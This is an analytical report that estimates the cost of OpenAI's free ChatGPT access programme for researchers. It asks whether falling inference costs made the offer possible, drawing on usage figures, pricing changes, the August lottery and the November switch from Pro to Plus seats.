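OpenAI's own researchers give an idea of how high use could go. According to Johnston and colleagues, the company doesn't limit how much AI its staff use. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 a day of inference at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. In a November sequel, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI put the median for October at $2,400 a day.

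A typical researcher uses $2,400 worth of service in a day, which is the list value of a free seat for a year. At July prices, that would buy nearly 1,200 of the 30-request tasks, or about 60 times as many as the heavy user in the table runs. If 100,000 researchers used that much on 250 days a year, their use would come to $60 billion a year at list prices.

The 100,000 researchers won't use agents as much as OpenAI's own researchers, who build these systems, know them better than almost anyone and work mostly on code and computer experiments. A marine biologist, for example, spends much of the year on boats and in laboratories, where an agent can do little. Use was also much lower inside OpenAI before October. On 11 June, the median employee across the whole company had Codex working for 2.5 hours in total, while the top 1% averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day by running several agents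 at once.

The largest individual bill in this report is that of Peter Steinberger, who developed the agent software OpenClaw and joined OpenAI in February. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes a bill of $1,305,088.81 for 30 days, which OpenAI covered. A team of three ran about 100 copies of Codex, which made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens. The same amount would have paid for more than 6,500 Pro accounts that month.

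The 30-request example's total of $2.02 looks reasonable for a task of that size when checked against Steinberger's bill. His requests averaged about 79,000 tokens and cost 17 cents each, compared with 64,000 tokens and just under 7 cents in the example. Much of the difference in cost may come from a faster, more expensive mode, since The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the price of the same work at $300,000 to $1.3 million, depending on speed. At the low end of that range, each request would cost about 4 cents, which is less than in the example.

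### Falling prices and growing use

The three cases use July prices, which are out of date. At Sol's August prices, the heavy user's 400 tasks cost $620 a month instead of $808. If GPT-6.1 Sol uses the same number of tokens, they would cost about $240 at the prices OpenAI listed for it in October. The list price of this work therefore fell by 70% in about three months, much more than the 30% that the published efficiency gains might explain.

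Prices have also fallen steeply over the longer term. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. An earlier analysis, summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, found that the price per token at equal performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. Both estimates measure what customers pay, not what providers spend to run the models.

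If OpenAI's serving cost fell 13-fold in a year, the steady user's 40 tasks would cost the company about $3 a month instead of $40. The cost would stay at $40 only if this researcher ran 520 tasks a month, or 26 every working day. People who work with agents have increased their use about that fast. In July, the median OpenAI researcher was using $162 a day, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI revealed how much its researchers spend on programming AI agents*. The $2,400 in October is 15 times as much. Some of the increase may reflect a switch to Astra, which costs 2.5 times as much per token as Sol, but most of it must come from more use.

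Outside OpenAI, people are giving agents bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how long each Codex request would have taken an experienced person. The share of users on personal plans who made at least one request a month estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The number of messages has grown much more slowly. OpenAI reported that monthly messages on advanced science grew by nearly 50% in 2025, but message counts don't measure how big each job is.

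Companies that pay by the token have already found that lower prices don't guarantee lower bills. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that the price of tokens had dipped to 99 cents per million by 5 September. Yet Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months after encouraging staff to use as much AI as they could, and then had to cap spending.

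The 13-fold figure also applies to a fixed level of performance. A biologist who was happy with Sol in July could get the same quality for much less a year later. But OpenAI promised its researchers the most capable models, and moving to each new flagship gives them better answers instead of a cheaper seat.

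## Did cheaper agents make the free offer possible?

Constantin had particular savings in mind. The article's summary describes OpenAI's engineering post as an account of how the company cut "its agents' token costs to afford moves like it". For that to be right, four things have to be true:

1. OpenAI's serving cost fell by a meaningful amount.
2. The fall applied to what researchers received, including Sol Pro.
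3. Without the fall, OpenAI would not have made the offer.
4. OpenAI spent the savings on free seats, and not on lower prices, growing demand or profit.

If only the first two are true, the savings made the free seats cheaper. They made the seats possible only if OpenAI would otherwise have kept its models behind a paywall, and that is much harder to show.

### How far the savings reach

OpenAI's serving costs very probably fell. The main reason for doubt is that OpenAI is the only source for the percentages and gave no dates, so some of the savings may have come too late to influence a decision announced on 29 July. But OpenAI lowered two prices the next day, which would have been costly if it had exaggerated the savings. The two published gains together suggest a cut of about 30%, which is a reasonable working figure.

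The savings also applied to most of what researchers received, because Codex, ChatGPT Work and the GPT-5.6 models are the products the engineers worked on. The effect on Sol Pro is less clear. In 2025, OpenAI described the Pro version of an earlier model, GPT-5, as the ordinary model with "parallel test-time compute", which generally means the system works through a question several times at once and then settles on an answer. OpenAI didn't explain in its launch post for the programme whether Sol Pro works the same way.

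If it does, the faster GPU code and the better draft model should help Sol Pro at least as much as ordinary Sol. Most of the work on a hard question is writing out long reasoning, which a draft model speeds up. Changes to the harness would help less, since a mathematician who asks for a proof in a single message doesn't send 30 requests with a growing history.

The bill can therefore be far larger even when the percentage saved is the same. Suppose a Pro answer takes eight times as much computation as an ordinary one. After a 30% cut, it still takes 5.6 times as much as an ordinary answer did before. A researcher who had used only Sol would cancel the whole saving by sending about 6 in every 100 questions to Sol Pro. The factor of eight is invented, but OpenAI does ration its Pro models. Even subscribers who pay $100 or more a month have a weekly limit on messages to GPT-6 Pro, according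 to the November version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

So the savings made each seat cheaper than it would have been, but including Sol Pro may have added more to the cost than the engineers saved.

### Would OpenAI have made the offer anyway?

OpenAI was offering free AI tools and resources before GPT-5.6 existed. In late 2025 it launched ChatGPT for Teachers, a free workspace for American schoolteachers with search, file uploads, image generation and data analysis. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches Free ChatGPT for Teachers* gives the original end date as June 2027, which OpenAI has since extended to June 2028. In January 2026 it launched Prism, a workspace for writing and analysing research, which The Hans India's *OpenAI Launches ‘Prism’* describes as free to anyone with a personal ChatGPT account. OpenAI had also given a group of universities $50 million worth of AI resources, as SiliconANGLE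 noted.

OpenAI's wish to reach scientists also predated the savings. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reported in January, when the company's newest model was GPT-5.2, that it was urging policymakers to open frontier AI to more people for research.

These precedents show that OpenAI didn't need July's savings to give something away, but they are weaker evidence about the offer to researchers. A teacher planning lessons in a chat window uses far less computation than a biologist running several agents, and ChatGPT for Teachers had much lower usage limits than a $200 plan. OpenAI might have been willing to pay for free chat but not for free agents.

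We can say fairly exactly when a saving would change that decision. Suppose OpenAI expects each seat to bring it a benefit worth B dollars a month, in later sales, feedback or goodwill, and a seat costs C dollars a month to serve before the savings. Without the savings, the seat is worth offering if B is greater than C. With a 30% cut, it is worth offering if B is greater than 0.7C. The cut changes the answer only if

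0.7C < B < C

For the cheaper of the two user mixes estimated earlier, the average seat cost $34 a month before the cut and $24 after it. The savings would have changed OpenAI's decision only if it valued a seat at between $24 and $34 a month. At $50, it would have made the offer without the cut, and at $15, it would have refused even after the cut. The actual value could lie in that range, but there is no particular reason to expect it to.

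The size of OpenAI's total bill further weakens Constantin's argument. In the more expensive mix, 100,000 seats cost $83 million a year after the cut. A 30% saving would cover that if OpenAI's serving costs had been at least about $280 million a year, and with hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI almost certainly spends more. So the savings were probably large enough to pay for the programme. But if the programme costs so little compared with the total, OpenAI could probably have paid for it without the savings.

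It is more plausible that the cost cut made the programme larger than that it made it possible. Companies often set a budget first and then see how much it buys. If OpenAI had set aside $28 million a year, that would have paid for 70,000 seats before the cut and 100,000 after it, assuming the cheaper mix.

"Cheaper inference" could also mean the whole fall in costs over the past year or two, including more than the changes in the July post. If OpenAI's own costs had fallen 13-fold in a year, as Epoch AI estimated for customers' prices, the use that costs $28 million a year would have cost about $370 million a year earlier. That is well above the $250 million the company mentioned for all its outside science projects, and OpenAI plausibly would not have made the offer at that cost. In this broader sense, cheaper inference probably did make the offer possible, but that is little evidence about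 the effect of kernels, caching or the other changes the five engineers described.

### Where else the savings could have gone

Money saved on one thing can pay for any other, so nobody can trace a dollar saved by a faster kernel to a researcher's free access. We can still ask how much of the savings was left after OpenAI's other uses for the money.

Price cuts may have used up everything OpenAI saved on serving customers who pay by the token. Suppose a given amount of work on Terra sold for $100 and cost OpenAI $50 to serve. A 20% cut in serving cost saves $10, but the 20% price cut of 30 July gives up $20. The gap is wider on Luna, whose price fell 80%. Lower prices can attract enough extra business to make up the difference, though that business also needs GPUs. OpenAI kept the whole saving on Sol for about three weeks, until Sol's price also fell in August.

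The best reply to this objection is that the monthly prices of ChatGPT Plus and the $200 Pro plan didn't fall, so OpenAI kept whatever it saved on subscribers unless they used the service more. They probably did use it more, since Codex users on personal plans were already giving agents much longer jobs by May.

OpenAI can use efficiency gains for purposes other than free access, as its changes to the Pro plan in the autumn show. At the end of September, the company reopened the plan to new customers with a smaller usage allowance but kept the price at $200. The version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* from that time said the reduction was "to reflect our increasingly efficient models". Existing subscribers were to keep their old allowance only until 29 October.

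If an efficient model uses less of the allowance on each task, a smaller allowance can cover the same amount of work. The customer is then no worse off than before, and OpenAI keeps the benefit as profit or spare capacity. Many customers nevertheless saw the smaller allowance as a cut. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, reported that OpenAI reversed course on 30 October after a backlash.

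OpenAI doubled the allowance for ChatGPT Work and Codex on the $100 and $500 Pro plans. McNeal wrote that it was doubling the limits on all the Pro plans, but on the $200 plan it doubled only the new, smaller allowance, which brought it back to the old level. Subscribers who still had the old allowance saw no change. The Plus allowance also stayed the same.

All of this happened after the July decision, so it can't show what OpenAI planned to do with the savings that summer. But OpenAI first used a later efficiency gain to give paying customers a smaller allowance for the same price, then gave the gain back when they complained. Free researchers were one of several groups that needed the same GPUs.

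### Other reasons to give seats away

Savings could explain how OpenAI pays for free access for researchers, but not why it chose to offer it. Journalists and OpenAI have given several reasons.

Future sales are the most obvious reason for the free offer. SiliconANGLE made this point at launch, and Outlook Business added that the programme could spread OpenAI's technology through universities and build long-term relationships with scientists. OpenAI already sells universities an institution-wide product, ChatGPT Edu, and it arranges the free seats through that workspace at universities that have one. A university whose best-known professors rely on ChatGPT may find it hard to cancel its contract.

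OpenAI uses free months in other offers to sell subscriptions. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT Back to School offer for students*, a student enters a payment method, gets Plus free for a limited time and then pays $20 a month unless they cancel. OpenAI's instructions for researchers include a checkout step but don't mention an automatic switch to a paid plan.

Individual subscriptions might cover the cost of the programme, though not easily. In the cheaper mix, a Pro-level seat costs about $280 a year to serve. A steady user who later pays $200 a month costs $28 a month to serve, leaving a margin of roughly $2,060 a year. About 14 in every 100 members would have to become steady, paying users for a year to cover the cost of the free access. Heavy users are the most likely to buy Pro, but by the same estimates they cost $283 a month to serve, so OpenAI would lose money on them. A university contract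 would be worth more than an individual subscription. OpenAI hasn't published what it expects from either.

OpenAI's own launch post gave expert feedback as a reason for the offer, saying it would help the company see where its models fall short. They still have many shortcomings. R&D World describes an experiment from the same day in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of resources to answer questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had misjudged what was good enough to publish and had failed to back out of dead ends. Someone without research experience might miss both faults, so a working scientist's complaints are more useful to OpenAI than an ordinary user's.

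OpenAI also learns from how members use the service. Under the terms, it can study their use and publish aggregate results, as Liao and colleagues did for the summer pilot.

The same research provides publicity. In a survey of pilot members, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Researchers also estimated that their work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). That figure is based on people's guesses about their own work, with no comparison group, but OpenAI can still use it to promote its product.

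Altman gave a more high-minded reason in a post on X quoted by Outlook Business. He wrote that OpenAI was close to models that would greatly accelerate discovery, and that the best approach was to "empower scientists, not to try to figure out everything ourselves". This may well be sincere, and it fits the company's earlier efforts. It would also be a reason to make the offer even if it cost OpenAI somewhat more.

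Competition probably played some part. Anthropic launched an AI for Science programme in 2025 that gave selected research projects free credits for its models. Google promotes its Co-Scientist system with the claim, reported by R&D World, that it took two days to hypothesise the mechanism that a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. Both companies want scientists to build working habits around their tools, and those habits may be hard to change later. But OpenAI's launch post doesn't mention either company's work with scientists, so it is only a guess that OpenAI was responding to them.

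The savings could still have mattered, because OpenAI could have wanted scientists as customers and needed lower costs to afford the free seats. But each of these reasons raises B, the value of a seat to OpenAI in the inequality above, and a higher B makes it more likely that the company would have made the offer even at the old cost.

### The August lottery

OpenAI's actions after July offer a partial test. If cheaper inference had removed the main obstacle to free access, OpenAI should have been able to admit researchers about as fast as they applied.

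Within twelve days of the launch, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 seats when collaborators are counted. On 10 August it sent new applicants to a waitlist and announced that a lottery among eligible applicants would fill the first 10,000 seats. If all the applications were eligible and each was for five seats, about 15% would succeed. Applicants who weren't selected stayed eligible for later rounds.

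OpenAI could have admitted all of them and still been below its target of 100,000. By the earlier estimates, the additional 55,000 seats would have cost $16 million to $46 million for a year, depending on the number of heavy users. The roughly $200 million left in the research commitment would cover that, though not all of that money is for free seats.

OpenAI may have been short of staff time or GPUs rather than money. It wrote that the pause would let it concentrate on supporting the first group, which it had promised training and specialist help. Staff also had to check who was eligible. The lottery is weak evidence of either shortage, because OpenAI had announced a first cohort of 10,000 from the start. By mid-November, 20,000 researchers had joined, twice the planned number.

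### Twice as many researchers on a smaller plan

The November change is more informative. On 16 November, OpenAI raised the target to 200,000 researchers and announced 50,000 new grants, to be awarded in order of application from 23 November. It dropped the lottery after feedback from researchers. Each grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators, so this round could reach 150,000 people. But the new grants come with ChatGPT Plus instead of Pro.

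OpenAI's help page for the programme gives the length of a grant as up to 12 months. At list prices, a full year for 150,000 people would come to:

| Plan | Monthly price | 150,000 seats for a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plus | $20 | $36 million |
| Pro, cheapest tier | $100 | $180 million |
| Pro, as in the July offer | $200 | $360 million |

The actual total for Plus will probably be a little lower, because collaborators who join late get only the months left on the grant.

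The target doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 seats, while the programme's value at list prices fell from $240 million to about $91 million for a year. The first figure is for 100,000 Pro-level seats. The second counts the 20,000 existing seats at Pro prices and another 180,000 at Plus prices.

The maximum OpenAI might have to spend on serving members fell even further. In April, The Decoder's *OpenAI halves its Pro price to $100 for heavy Codex users* listed Pro's usage as 5 or 20 times that of Plus, depending on the tier. If the $200 tier gets the higher multiple, 100,000 members on that tier who all reached their limits would use as much as 2 million Plus users at theirs. Under the November plan, 20,000 Pro-level members and 180,000 on Plus would use as much as 580,000 Plus users, or 71% less. OpenAI has changed its limits since April, so the ratio may be slightly different now.

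New members probably don't get the most expensive models either. The Decoder's table listed Pro reasoning only under the Pro plan, although OpenAI warns that the models in the researchers' workspace can differ from the standard plan's. Usage limits on Plus may also tighten. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* reported in August that OpenAI was testing a single allowance for Chat and Work and planned to extend it to Plus in December. A chemist who spends the morning on a long literature review in Work could then have less left for questions in Chat.

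Awards from the first round "retain their applicable terms", according to the help page, which refers members to their award details for their seats and dates. A biologist who got a year of Pro-level access in August 2026 should have it until August 2027. Someone who applied the same week and lost the lottery can now get a plan whose list price is a tenth of Pro's.

EconoTimes reported that OpenAI switched to Plus because most pilot members' use would have fitted within that plan's limits, and because the switch would let OpenAI reach more research teams.

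The two reasons may conflict. A member whose use fits within Plus costs OpenAI about the same on either plan. If nearly everyone stays within the Plus limits, the switch frees very little computing power for additional teams unless the minority who exceeded them were expensive to serve.

The earlier estimates show how this could happen. In the cheaper mix, 5% of members run 400 agent tasks a month and account for 60% of the cost. If Plus limited them to 100 tasks, the other 95% would notice no difference, but the average cost of a seat would fall from about $24 a month to $13. The money for 100,000 Pro-level seats would then pay for about 181,000 Plus seats. The 100-task limit is invented, so it means little that the result is close to OpenAI's new target.

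This reading suggests that the cost of a seat still limited the offer in November. By then, the list price of the same agent work had fallen by about 70% since July, assuming the newer model used as many tokens as the older one, but OpenAI would no longer give new members the plan it had advertised in the summer.

The other reading is that OpenAI simply preferred to reach more people. The smaller teams support this, because reducing the number of collaborators from four to two saves nothing per seat but spreads 150,000 seats over 50,000 teams instead of 30,000. Collaborators can now also come from other institutions. If most members hardly used the extra capacity, it made sense to stop offering it even if it cost OpenAI very little.

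Both readings are probably right in part. OpenAI could have given 200,000 people Pro if it had been willing to pay for whatever they used, so a preference for breadth doesn't by itself explain the smaller plan. OpenAI must also have wanted to limit something, perhaps GPU time or the offer's value on paper. If it counts seats at list price, 200,000 years of Pro would come to $480 million, nearly twice the figure it gave for its whole research commitment. Switching to Plus would solve that problem even if it saved no GPU time.

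The November change suggests that the cost of a seat affects how many seats OpenAI gives away and what they include, which supports Constantin's general idea. But it counts against the stronger claim that July's savings had made Pro-level access for 100,000 researchers affordable, because OpenAI stopped offering those seats to new applicants when it had filled about a fifth of them.
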